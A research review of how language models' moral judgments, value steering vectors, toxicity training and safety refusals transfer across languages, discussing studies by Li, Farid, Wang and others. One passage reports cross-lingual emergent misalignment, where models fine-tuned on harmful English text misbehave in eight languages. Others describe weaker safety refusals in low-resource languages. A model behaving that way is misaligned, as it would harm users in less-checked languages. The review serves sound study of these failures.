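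The results for single values confirm that a distinction that can be read from a model doesn't always have much influence on its behaviour. When the team used the vectors as classifiers on unseen dilemmas, freedom was one of the two easiest values to recognise and rule of law one of the two hardest. But steering Qwen3-8B raised its Chinese support rate for rule of law by 15.62 points and lowered the rate for freedom by 0.17. The effect of a value's vector also depended on the language, with gains for rule of law ranging from 8.48 points in English to 29.15 in Japanese.

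### Do the vectors carry the values?

Option A always upholds the value, and the paper does not report swapping the order. This could affect both the scores and the vectors. If the texts used to build a vector included the letters, the vector may partly encode "A rather than B". Adding it would then raise the support rate in any language that uses the same letters, so successful transfer from Chinese to French would be unsurprising.

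A preference for the letter A can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped freedom about as much as rule of law. Scores also rose on the Likert question, which doesn't involve a choice between letters. The team also steered models on 371 open-ended Chinese questions from FLAMES, a safety benchmark, and the answers became less harmful in all four categories tested.

Still, the format of a question can strongly affect a steering vector. Sauter and Schirmer gave the model each English dilemma in three formats, one of which used the letters A and B. For the same change to a dilemma, the difference vectors from two formats had average cosine similarities of only 0.20 to 0.50. C-Voices used the same format in every language, so the shared format may explain some of the transfer.

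A more serious possibility is that the vectors carry general approval. Many of the competing values are plain vices, with justice set against nepotism and trading money for power, and friendliness against revenge. The average difference between the two kinds of option would then reflect a good deal of the general contrast between decency and selfishness, along with whatever is specific to justice or friendliness. In one FLAMES example that fits this reading, a user asks how young women who sell sex in karaoke bars avoid inspections. Before steering, Qwen2.5-32B listed some methods, and afterwards it refused and recommended reporting crimes to the police. The team counts this as a gain for the rule of law, but a vector for general harmlessness could have had the same effect.

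A simple test would be to apply the friendliness vector to dilemmas about the rule of law. If it worked as well as the rule-of-law vector, the shared element would be approval of good conduct in general. Yuemei Xu and colleagues do not report this comparison. They found that Qwen3-8B gained 1.62 points when they steered the layers they had selected, and 0.48 when they steered an equal number of randomly chosen layers. This supports their choice of layers, but it can't show what the value vectors contain, because both versions used them.

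*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a design that reduces this problem, though only in English. Its vectors contrast moral breaches with breaches of ordinary social norms, so much of the general disapproval should cancel out. Adding a foundation's vector still raised the model's score for that foundation on the MFQ-2 questionnaire. The score changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted the models' political answers in line with the known association between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and purity, which a vector for general approval would be unlikely to do.

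In the same study, assistant training also changed how strongly the vectors acted. It more than tripled the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and reduced it by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. This change could also differ between languages.

### Training in one language

Unlike steering, which lasts only while researchers add the vector, training permanently changes the model's parameters. The clearest evidence that its effects cross languages concerns toxic text. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. Their 24,576 pairs were all in English, and each contained an abusive and a harmless continuation of the same prompt.

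The researchers then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts designed to provoke abuse, generating 25 continuations for each prompt. Averaged over the languages, the small multilingual model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. The drop was proportionally smaller in larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B, probably because the researchers retrained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

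Li, Yong and Bach also found part of the mechanism. Using a probe trained on English comments, they identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons (single units of the network) that promoted toxic words. Some of these promoted words of similar meaning in several languages at once. Suppressing all 36 in the original model cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Suppressing neurons gives stronger evidence than adding a vector, because it shows that the model's toxic output depended on them. Training on English pairs had reduced the activity of these neurons in every language tested.

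Toxicity is largely a matter of how a model talks, however, and a model can stop insulting people but still give the same advice about lying to them. *Histoires Morales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to moral choice, using 12,000 short stories in English and French. In one, Todd is out with friends when his parents call, and he either answers and promises to ring back or ignores them and goes to a bar. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to prefer either the moral or the immoral actions. Just 84 examples had a visible effect, and after 840 the model almost always assigned a higher probability to the kind of action it was trained to prefer.

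Leteno and colleagues compared training in French with training in English, and found the French preferences slightly harder to shift. They leave multilingual training to future work. Their stories would suit a test of whether training in one language carries over to the other, since French annotators accepted 98% of a sample of the moral norms. If a model trained on the immoral French actions also came to favour the immoral English ones, the result would concern moral choices directly. It would still be worth asking the model for its verdicts, because a model can assign a high probability to an action in a story without endorsing it.

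The effects of harmful training can also spread between languages. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated matters. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested this with the Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion parameters. After training on harmful English text, the models misbehaved to some degree in all eight languages tested, including Turkish, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The languages also appeared to share a direction for misalignment inside the network, and those whose representations overlapped most with it were the most affected.

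The shared direction may not mean that the models learned a general disposition to do harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once the paper controlled for response length. Even harmless fine-tuning can change how often a model complies with dangerous requests, by different amounts in different languages. To measure how far misalignment spreads, a cross-lingual study therefore needs to compare the misaligned model with a second model trained on harmless English text of the same length and style.

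### Which languages a change reaches

Transfer is strongest between languages that the model represents similarly. For steering vectors unrelated to morality, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that performance fell as the distance between two languages' representations grew. Li, Yong and Bach measured how accurately mGPT's hidden states matched sentences in each language with their English translations. This accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English improved most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and also had the least training text of the 17 languages.

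*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests also depend partly on internal pathways that languages share. In a control test by Xu, Dong and colleagues, value vectors from one language changed behaviour in others. But *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns behind safe behaviour in English. That evidence is correlational, though it agrees with the toxicity results. If a developer corrects a model's behaviour in English, the correction will probably be weakest in the languages the model knows least well, where it is also hardest to check.

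## If the concepts are shared, why do the verdicts differ?

For English and Chinese, the best-supported explanation is that models weigh similar considerations in both languages but condemn people less readily when they reason in Chinese. Models could then reach different verdicts even with shared moral concepts, like those that probes have found in the middle layers.

This explanation rests mainly on one behavioural study and may not extend to Arabic, Hindi or Spanish. Research on factual questions suggests a mechanism, in which a model computes the answer in its shared middle layers but fails to convert it correctly into the target language. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this for moral judgments.

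### Separating the story's language from the reasoning's

A model that receives a question in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by giving models each story in both languages and telling them to reason in either English or Chinese. In two of the four resulting conditions, the story and the reasoning were in different languages.

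The study used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 1,048 stories came from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval, rewritten in the same first-person style. Nine models completed all four conditions, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. Four others completed only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

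The models were generally more lenient than Reddit users, condemning 39.6% of the Reddit narrators on average, compared with the users' 53.6%. They condemned even fewer in Chinese, with an average 5.6 percentage points lower in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one.

To find out which language was responsible, let Y(s, r) be the percentage of narrators that a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language r. The two effects are

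input effect = ½ × (|Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)|)

reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)|)

Each effect changes one language while the other stays fixed. The table gives averages over the nine models, with the flip rates calculated from the published figures for each model:

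| | Reddit stories | CMoralEval stories |
|---|---|---|
| Change in condemnation rate, input language | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
| Change in condemnation rate, reasoning language | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
| Verdicts that flip, input language | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Verdicts that flip, reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |

The language a model reasoned in had twice the effect on how often it condemned people. But it did not flip more individual verdicts, and on the CMoralEval stories it flipped fewer.

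### Why equal numbers of flips can have unequal effects

The change in the condemnation rate depends on the direction of the flips as well as their number. Suppose that changing the reasoning language flips 20 of 100 verdicts, 14 towards leniency and 6 towards condemnation. The condemnation rate falls by 8 points. If changing the input language also flips 20 verdicts, but 12 towards leniency and 8 towards condemnation, the rate falls by only 4 points.

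The real flips show a similar imbalance. In a further analysis of eight models on the Reddit stories, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in reasoning language. The verdict flipped in 2,518 pairs, 1,710 towards leniency and 808 towards condemnation. The difference of 902 is 6.9% of all pairs, close to the average effect in the table.

Flips caused by the input language were more evenly balanced between harsher and more lenient verdicts, as they would be if translation changed borderline verdicts in arbitrary directions. But the condemnation rate moved by 3.5 points in Li and colleagues' measurements, which is more than chance alone would typically produce. If 155 of the 847 Reddit verdicts flipped and each flip were equally likely to go either way, the rate would typically move by about 1.2 points. Some models became harsher with Chinese stories and others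 more lenient, so there was no significant common direction.

A changed verdict affects the user whether it becomes harsher or more lenient, so the two languages matter about equally for consistency between individual answers. Reasoning language matters more for a model's overall severity.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Changing the reasoning language moved Ernie's condemnation rate by more than 20 points on the Reddit stories, while changing either the input or the reasoning language moved Claude's by less than 3. When Li and colleagues repeated the four conditions with Google Translate and eight models, the average effects were 7.8 points for reasoning and 3.4 for input. Without Ernie, they would have been 4.9 and 2.9. Reasoning language still has the larger effect, but Ernie accounts for much of the twofold difference.

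The effects of input and reasoning language also depend on the type of story. On the Reddit stories, 13.3% of Claude's verdicts flipped when the input language changed, and the same share flipped when the reasoning language changed. On the CMoralEval stories, 17.1% flipped with the input language and 10.1% with the reasoning language. Grok, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS were also relatively more sensitive to input language on the CMoralEval stories.

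One of the published tables seems to contain errors. It shows Grok's condemnation rate on English Reddit stories rising from 34.4% to 53.6% with Chinese reasoning, but Li and colleagues report elsewhere that changing the reasoning language flipped only 12.0% of Grok's verdicts. A rate can't move by 19 points if only 12% of verdicts change. The effects and flip rates above do not come from that table.

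### Calibration drift and value drift

A model that becomes more lenient in Chinese may have the same priorities but judge less severely overall, which Li and colleagues call calibration drift. The alternative is value drift, in which the priorities themselves change. For instance, loyalty might count for more than harm in one language and less in the other.

They distinguished the two with a logistic model, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Five language models first scored every story from −2 to 2 on moral foundations such as care and loyalty. A high score means that the narrator was guided by that concern, and a low one that the narrator acted against it. Li and colleagues split authority into family and institutional authority, which made seven scores. If P is the probability that a model condemns the narrator, then

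log(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

where the x's are the scores, the w's are the weights the model gives them, and b is its baseline severity. Calibration drift is a change in b, and value drift is a change in the relative sizes of the w's.

Suppose the weighted considerations in a story add up to 0.2 in both languages, while the baseline is 0 in English and −0.5 in Chinese. The totals are 0.2 and −0.3, so the probability of "wrong" is 0.55 in English and 0.43 in Chinese. If the model gives the more probable answer, it will judge the narrator wrong only in English. Calibration drift, like a difference in thresholds, changes verdicts mainly in borderline cases.

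Value drift can make a model more likely to condemn some stories and less likely to condemn others. For example, a model might give harm a weight of 1 and disloyalty a weight of 0.5 in English, reverse those weights in Chinese, and have a baseline of 0 in both languages. The probability that it condemns a story involving only harm would then fall from 0.73 in English to 0.62 in Chinese. For a story involving only disloyalty, the probability would rise from 0.62 to 0.73.

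Li and colleagues found mostly calibration drift. Changing the reasoning language on the Reddit stories shifted the baseline by 0.36 on average, but it shifted the weight of any single moral foundation by only 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking of the weights stayed similar across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Ernie is the clearest case. On English Reddit stories its baseline fell from 0.22 with English reasoning to −0.73 with Chinese. If all seven scores were zero, that would lower the probability of condemnation from 0.55 to 0.33. Its weight on care, the most influential foundation, hardly moved, from −0.76 to −0.75. (The weight is negative because models are more forgiving of narrators who try to avoid harm.)

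This is good evidence for a general change in severity, but it doesn't rule out a change in values. With only seven foundations, swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.89. Small changes in weight can also add up. A change of 0.12 in the weight of a foundation that scores 2 moves the total by 0.24, which is not far below the average change in the baseline.

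The direction of the flips suggests that changes in the baseline don't explain all of them. If only the baseline changed, all of a model's flips would go the same way, but about a third of the flips went towards condemnation. Some of these may come from models such as GLM-4.6, whose baseline rose with Chinese reasoning on English stories. The rest would have to come from random variation, changes in weights, or features of the stories that the seven scores don't capture. Those features matter, since the formula ranks a condemned story above an acquitted one only about 77% of the time.

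Leniency may not be limited to Chinese. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* tested nine languages and found that ratings of stories about institutions were consistently most permissive in Hindi. The quality of each country's institutions did not explain this, because Hindi did not have the lowest score on the paper's index. The result could be explained by the model being more lenient in Hindi generally, or by it choosing milder ratings in languages it handles less well.

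### Same framework or different frameworks?

Li and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. In their discussion, they write that models "do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese", but apply the same priorities more leniently. They conclude, however, that the language a model reasons in "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts".

The second statement relies on a few selected cases. In one, a woman learns from her husband's background check that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage, and she tells their parents. The all-English answer condemned her for violating her brother's privacy. The all-Chinese answer supported her because she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility within the family. In another, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The English answer treated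 this as censorship, and the Chinese one as keeping order online.

The two statements can be partly reconciled because the rank correlation describes averages over many stories, while Li and colleagues chose cases where the verdict flipped and the moral emphasis shifted greatly. The cases also compare the all-English condition with the all-Chinese one, so they can't show which of the two languages caused the difference.

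The first case also suggests a third possibility, in which the x's change. According to Li and colleagues, the English answer treats the disclosure as disloyal to the brother, while the Chinese answer treats the secret as disloyal to the family. A language model could give loyalty the same weight in both languages and still reach opposite verdicts because it applies the concept to different people. This would be neither calibration drift nor value drift in the strict sense. The logistic model could miss it because it uses scores for the story, not the language model's interpretation of the story in each condition.

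### What changes along with the reasoning language?

The instruction controls only the written reasoning. It also describes the model as a native speaker who thinks only in that language, which may lead the model to play a Chinese or an English-speaking character.

Models also didn't always reason in the language they were told to use. When Ernie was told to reason in English about Chinese stories, it did so for 37% of the Reddit stories and none of the CMoralEval ones. It reasoned about the Chinese CMoralEval stories in Chinese under both conditions, so any difference between those conditions must come from the instruction.

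In the six models that followed the language instruction at least 94% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5. In the three that followed it less often, the reasoning effect was 10.7 points. An effect that depends on the language actually written should be weaker when models don't follow the instruction. The larger effect may therefore reflect the assigned character, or just Ernie's unusual sensitivity.

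Li and colleagues tested the role-playing explanation by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. With this instruction, Ernie's Chinese verdicts differed from its English ones in 36.7% of cases, down from 50.0% with the usual Chinese instruction. The rate fell from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. But the test used only 30 stories, and the drops for Qwen and Claude each appear to come from a single verdict. The results therefore show little more than that the instruction doesn't reliably remove the difference.

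The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English in characters, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. Less deliberation could therefore explain some of the leniency. But the gap is hard to interpret because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same content. Comparing the number of distinct arguments would be more informative.

Li and colleagues also tested whether verdicts flip even when the reasoning stays similar. Across all pairs, 19.3% of verdicts flipped when the reasoning language changed. In the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5% flipped. Where both the reasoning and the final explanation were very similar, 2.9% flipped (32 of 1,092 pairs). They conclude that part of the effect comes from the content of the reasoning and part from how the model turns it into an answer.

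The drop to 2.9% is weaker evidence than it looks because the required format placed the verdict before the explanation. Two explanations may be similar because the model was justifying the same verdict in both. The 14.5% figure avoids that problem, but the measure of similarity is crude. Two texts that discuss the same quarrel in the same terms will score as similar even if only one ends by blaming the narrator. The remaining flips therefore don't prove that a model reached the same judgment in both languages and then reported it differently.

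### Reasons and value weights in six languages

Farid and colleagues studied a wider range of languages and also found that reasons vary less than verdicts. They took explanations from Qwen3.5 27B, their best-performing model, and had Llama 3.3 70B score how much each one relied on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for overall well-being, had the largest share in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 0.38, and care ethics also had a substantial share.

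The explanations were also structured similarly across languages. Llama checked them for 15 stages of reasoning, such as identifying the problem or weighing consequences. Identifying the problem and applying an ethical framework were among the most common stages in every language. The emphasis differed somewhat. Analysis of the people affected was most common in Arabic, and a clearly stated decision was least common in Hindi.

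An expert who checked 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations mostly agreed with Llama's scores. The average error per framework was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. The scores are accurate enough to support the broad pattern, but the errors matter when two frameworks have similar scores.

The prompts may have produced part of this agreement, because they told the model to use a particular ethical approach for several parts of the test. For instance, the Hindi prompt for utilitarian questions described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and the Chinese prompt for questions of duty explained what deontology emphasises. If the prompts recommend the same framework in every language, similar reasoning is partly a sign that the model followed instructions. Explanations written without such guidance would be better evidence of shared reasons.

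Farid and colleagues then examined which values were associated with the verdicts. They pooled 264,897 decisions on translated items and measured how strongly the words in each item suggested care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In English, Chinese and Russian alike, models were more likely to call an act permissible when an item contained more language of care and fairness, and less likely when it contained more language of loyalty, authority and sanctity.

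The other three languages had different profiles:

- **Arabic:** language of care and authority went with permissible verdicts, and language of loyalty and sanctity with the opposite.
- **Hindi:** loyalty had a strong positive weight (1.15) and sanctity a strong negative one (−1.58), while care did not predict permissible verdicts.
- **Spanish:** authority had a positive weight (0.93) and fairness a negative one (−0.58), and again care did not predict permissible verdicts.

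This looks like value drift. It may also be compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who tested only English and Chinese, two of the languages that share a profile in the larger study. Priorities could be the same in those two languages but differ in Hindi or Spanish. If so, a developer could correct a model's Chinese verdicts by adjusting its overall severity, but the same correction would not work in Hindi.

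The reconciliation is tentative because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues scored what guided the narrator, while Farid and colleagues counted morally loaded words. Stories about obeying and defying a manager can contain the same language of authority, so a positive weight on authority does not show that a model respects it more. The word lists were also translated from English. Poor translation alone can't explain the differences, because Hindi and Arabic both had unusual profiles even though the Hindi list did best in the back-translation check and the Arabic list did worst.

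Value profiles are also poor predictors of agreement on verdicts. On the English-origin items, Spanish verdicts were the closest to English ones even though the Spanish profile was different. Chinese verdicts differed from English ones slightly more often than Spanish verdicts did, even though Chinese and English shared a profile. Either the profiles miss much of what drives the verdicts, or differences in severity and comprehension matter more.

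In a second analysis, Farid and colleagues used UniMoral, which includes moral questionnaire scores from the people who judged its dilemmas. They tested whether those scores predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no moral foundation's scores did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This is weak evidence of how much weight the models give each foundation. The models are never given the questionnaire scores, so a model could give care a great deal of weight without its choices following differences in how much the annotators valued it.

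Applying the four-condition design to Hindi and Spanish would help settle the question. Researchers would score the same stories once, estimate the baseline and weights in each language, and check whether a change in the baseline alone predicts which verdicts flip.

### Answers lost in the last layers

These regressions don't show where inside a model the difference arises. For factual questions, researchers have found one place where shared knowledge can lead to different answers.

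In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied facts that a model recalled correctly in English but not in another language. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. They traced such answers through the model by converting each layer's hidden state into words and recording where the correct answer ranked among all possible tokens.

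In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the correct answer rose in the ranking from about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. At around layer 28, the model began to favour words in the question's language. When the model gave a wrong answer, the correct one had usually risen in the same way, but a competing answer overtook it in this last stage. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small BLOOM model.

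They then bypassed the last layers. If h is the hidden state at a chosen late layer, they estimated the final state as

f(h) = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed numbers fitted to questions the model had answered correctly, separately for each language. This shortcut raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%. The recovered answers must have been available before the layers that the shortcut skipped. The gains are modest, so the shortcut doesn't show that every inconsistency arises there.

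Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found the same kind of failure in word translation. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 108 language pairs and checked whether the right concept appeared at an intermediate layer in any language other than the source. If it did but the final word was wrong, they counted the error as a failure to convert the concept into the target language. Such failures made up more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. These failures were most important when the target language had little training text. When the source language had little training text, the models more often failed to find the concept at all.

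Other results suggest a smaller role for the last layers. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller Llama model on 2,862 facts in six languages. In their error analysis, which they illustrate with Japanese prompts, the model had found the correct English answer internally in only 21.7% of the failures. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never became the leading candidate in either language. Wang and colleagues looked at facts their model could recall in English, which excludes many facts it didn't know at all, and this helps explain why their results differ.

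Lu and colleagues also showed that the late failures are partly reversible. They steered the model with the average difference between its hidden states on translation tasks and on factual questions. When the model had the right English answer internally, it then translated that answer correctly 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. The model could evidently translate many of these answers but did not fully use that ability when recalling a fact.

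Similar internal representations therefore don't guarantee similar answers. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) replaced a name in an English sentence, such as "Paris", with its equivalent in another language. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, predictions for the two versions became more consistent from the middle layers onwards, then less consistent at the last layer. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

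### Could the same thing happen to moral verdicts?

The late-layer failure might explain differences in moral verdicts, but the published evidence concerns facts and words. Li and colleagues cite the work on factual answers as a reason the output language might matter, but they did not examine the models' internal states. Khandelwal and colleagues speculated in 2024 that verdicts in low-resource languages were either random or translations of a judgment the model had reached in English. They based this on the models' answers, including Llama 2's tendency to reply in English to Swahili and even Chinese prompts. Liga and colleagues located the components that influence moral judgment but did not compare languages.

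The analogy with facts has an important limit because moral verdicts are usually easier to write. To answer "Ottawa" in Chinese, a model must produce a particular Chinese name, which it may not do reliably. A moral verdict usually requires a common word. The tests by Li and colleagues required only the letter Y or N, whatever the language, and Farid and colleagues asked for a number. Trouble writing such answers in Chinese can therefore hardly explain why the verdicts differ.

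The verdicts more plausibly differ because of the written reasoning. Every word of it passes through the late layers and then becomes input for the words that follow. The model might represent a narrator's act in the same way in both languages, but describe it as "betraying a confidence" in English and "telling the family the truth" in Chinese. Each description would make different next steps more likely, and the verdict would follow from the text already written. This would explain why the reasoning language has a systematic effect even when the verdict is a single letter, but none of these studies has tested the hypothesis directly.

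Researchers could take a model's English reasoning about a story, remove any statement of the verdict, and translate the rest faithfully into Chinese. They would then give the model the Chinese story with that reasoning already in place and ask for its verdict. If the verdict matched the English one, the difference would come from what the model writes when it reasons in Chinese. If the model still gave its usual Chinese verdict, the difference would come from how it turns the same reasons into a judgment.

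Finding where in the network the English and Chinese runs diverge would require an intervention. Researchers could copy the hidden state from a middle layer of the English run into the Chinese run, just before the model gives its verdict, and let the remaining layers finish. If the middle layers already contained the same judgment in both languages, the model should still give the verdict it originally gave in Chinese. If it gave the English verdict instead, the two runs must have diverged before that layer.

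## Can matching answers hide different workings?

Matching answers can hide different workings, because rules based on different considerations often prohibit the same acts. There is much less evidence for this in multilingual models than for shared concepts behind different verdicts. Most of that evidence comes from research on training data, cultural knowledge and refusals of harmful requests. None of the studies below traces a matching moral verdict to different computations in two languages.

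### Two rules that usually agree

Suppose a model scores every act from 0 to 1 for harm (h) and for disrespect (d). In English it condemns an act when

h > 0.5,

and in Chinese when

0.4h + 0.6d > 0.5.

| Act | h | d | English total | Chinese total | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliating and robbing a neighbour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | both "wrong" |
| Returning a lost wallet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | both "not wrong" |
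| Courteously selling a useless medicine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | "wrong" only in English |
| Mocking a dead neighbour in private | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.58 | "wrong" only in Chinese |

The rules agree on every act that scores above 0.5 on both qualities or below 0.5 on both. They can disagree only when an act is harmful or disrespectful but not both.

How often the two rules disagree depends on the test items. If harm and disrespect varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the verdicts would differ on a third of all acts. But in everyday stories, harm and disrespect tend to go together. If disrespect always equalled harm, the Chinese rule would reduce to the English one, because 0.4h + 0.6h = h, and the flip rate would be zero. More items of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. A regression like the one Li and colleagues used wouldn't reveal it either, because many combinations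 of weights fit equally well when two scores rise and fall together.

Some real results look a little like this. Huang, Lu and Cai found that a model's scores in two languages were less closely correlated on contested stories than on the whole set. Rules that agree on easy cases but differ on contested ones would produce this drop, although correlations also tend to fall when scores cover a narrower range. In data from Farid and colleagues, Spanish verdicts were the closest to English ones even though the estimated value weights differed.

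A model can also give different reasons for the same verdict in different languages. When one model accepted the excuse about the overworked personal trainer, it cited the need for rest in Chinese and an objective cause external to the person in Spanish. Written explanations are an unreliable guide to a model's computation, so this only hints that the model reached the verdict differently in each language.

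### How easy test items mislead

The same problem affects probes. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the English hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and differed in length and style. In the hard test, they resembled each other on the surface. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program sounds violent but is harmless.

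The scores show how reliably the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The hard test suggests that in Amharic the English probe had mostly picked up features that merely accompany harmful requests. The easy test alone would have suggested that the model represents harm in much the same way in English and Amharic. Poor translation doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations did about equally well in a back-translation check, but the score fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

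The paper describes the "harmful" half of the hard test inconsistently, at one point calling it safe requests, so the exact figures need some caution. The failed transfer does not show whether the model represents harm differently in Amharic or barely represents it at all. A probe trained on Amharic text would help distinguish the two.

These results challenge the conclusion of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) that the three models it studied often represented the harm in a request but failed to act on it. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests, usually with a ranking score above 0.85. However, the harmless requests were clearly harmless, so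 the separation may partly reflect surface features.

Moral tests probably carry the same risk. Value vectors are least consistent in languages with little training text, and clear-cut test items could hide that inconsistency.

### Different training texts

Farid and colleagues searched a model's training data for the sources of its moral reasoning. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training text can be inspected, and OLMoTrace, which finds passages in that text that match the model's answers word for word. They traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to CMoralEval, and 970 answers to UniMoral in the five other languages.

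About 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched training text. On UniMoral, the figure ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. About 86% of the matched text was in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text equally. Farid and colleagues concluded that the model draws abstractions from its training data and does not simply repeat memorised judgments. But they capped the density of matched passages at 5%, which may have kept the overlap low however much the model copied.

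The sources differed by language:

- **Corpus:** a large web crawl called DCLM supplied more than 90% of the matching documents for English, 72% to 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian.
- **Training stage:** 96.4% of the English matches came from pretraining, the first and largest stage, while Russian matches came more often from later stages.
- **Cultural origin:** matches for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian came mostly from the corresponding part of the world. For Arabic and Spanish, the origin was often unclear.

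Farid and colleagues infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training evidence. This is plausible, but tracing OLMo's answers to training documents supports it only weakly. The tracing searches for exact wording, so it will find different sources in different languages almost regardless of how the model works. Even if OLMo had learned all its moral concepts from English, a Russian phrase in its answer could only match a document containing that phrase.

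A match also shows association, not cause, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. The pages that most often matched the Chinese answers include essay-writing services, commentary on video games and an article about a restaurant's design. Eight of the ten pages that most often matched the Arabic answers are in English, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly all Arabic matches were in Arabic. Many matches may involve stock phrases or formatting.

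Farid and colleagues also used different models for the two halves of their argument. They measured the similarity of reasoning in Qwen3.5 27B but traced the training data of OLMo, which learned mainly from English.

Even if a model's training text in two languages came from different sources, that wouldn't prove that the model works differently inside for each language. All the training text adjusts the same parameters, so the model could form a single concept of theft from both Russian novels and American court reports.

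### Neurons for particular cultures

Some researchers look for parts of a network that respond to only one language or culture. If a model judged acts in Persian with components it never used in German, matching judgments in the two languages would come from different parts of the network.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched for such components in four models, using texts from six cultures. They measured how often each neuron fired on each culture's texts and converted the rates into shares, p₁ to p₆, that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the shares:

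−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆)

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires for only one culture, and log 6, about 1.79, for one that fires equally for all six. Namazifard and Galke classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture-specific. On average, 56.7% of these were not also specific to the associated language. Switching off this group made the model worse at predicting texts from the culture concerned and had little effect on its predictions for the other cultures.

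Some of these neurons may still respond to language rather than culture. Namazifard and Galke identified language-specific neurons from Wikipedia, but their cultural texts also included slang, dialect and poetry. A neuron for informal Danish could therefore count as a neuron for Danish culture. They also found no neurons common to all six cultures, but selecting for low entropy rules out such neurons.

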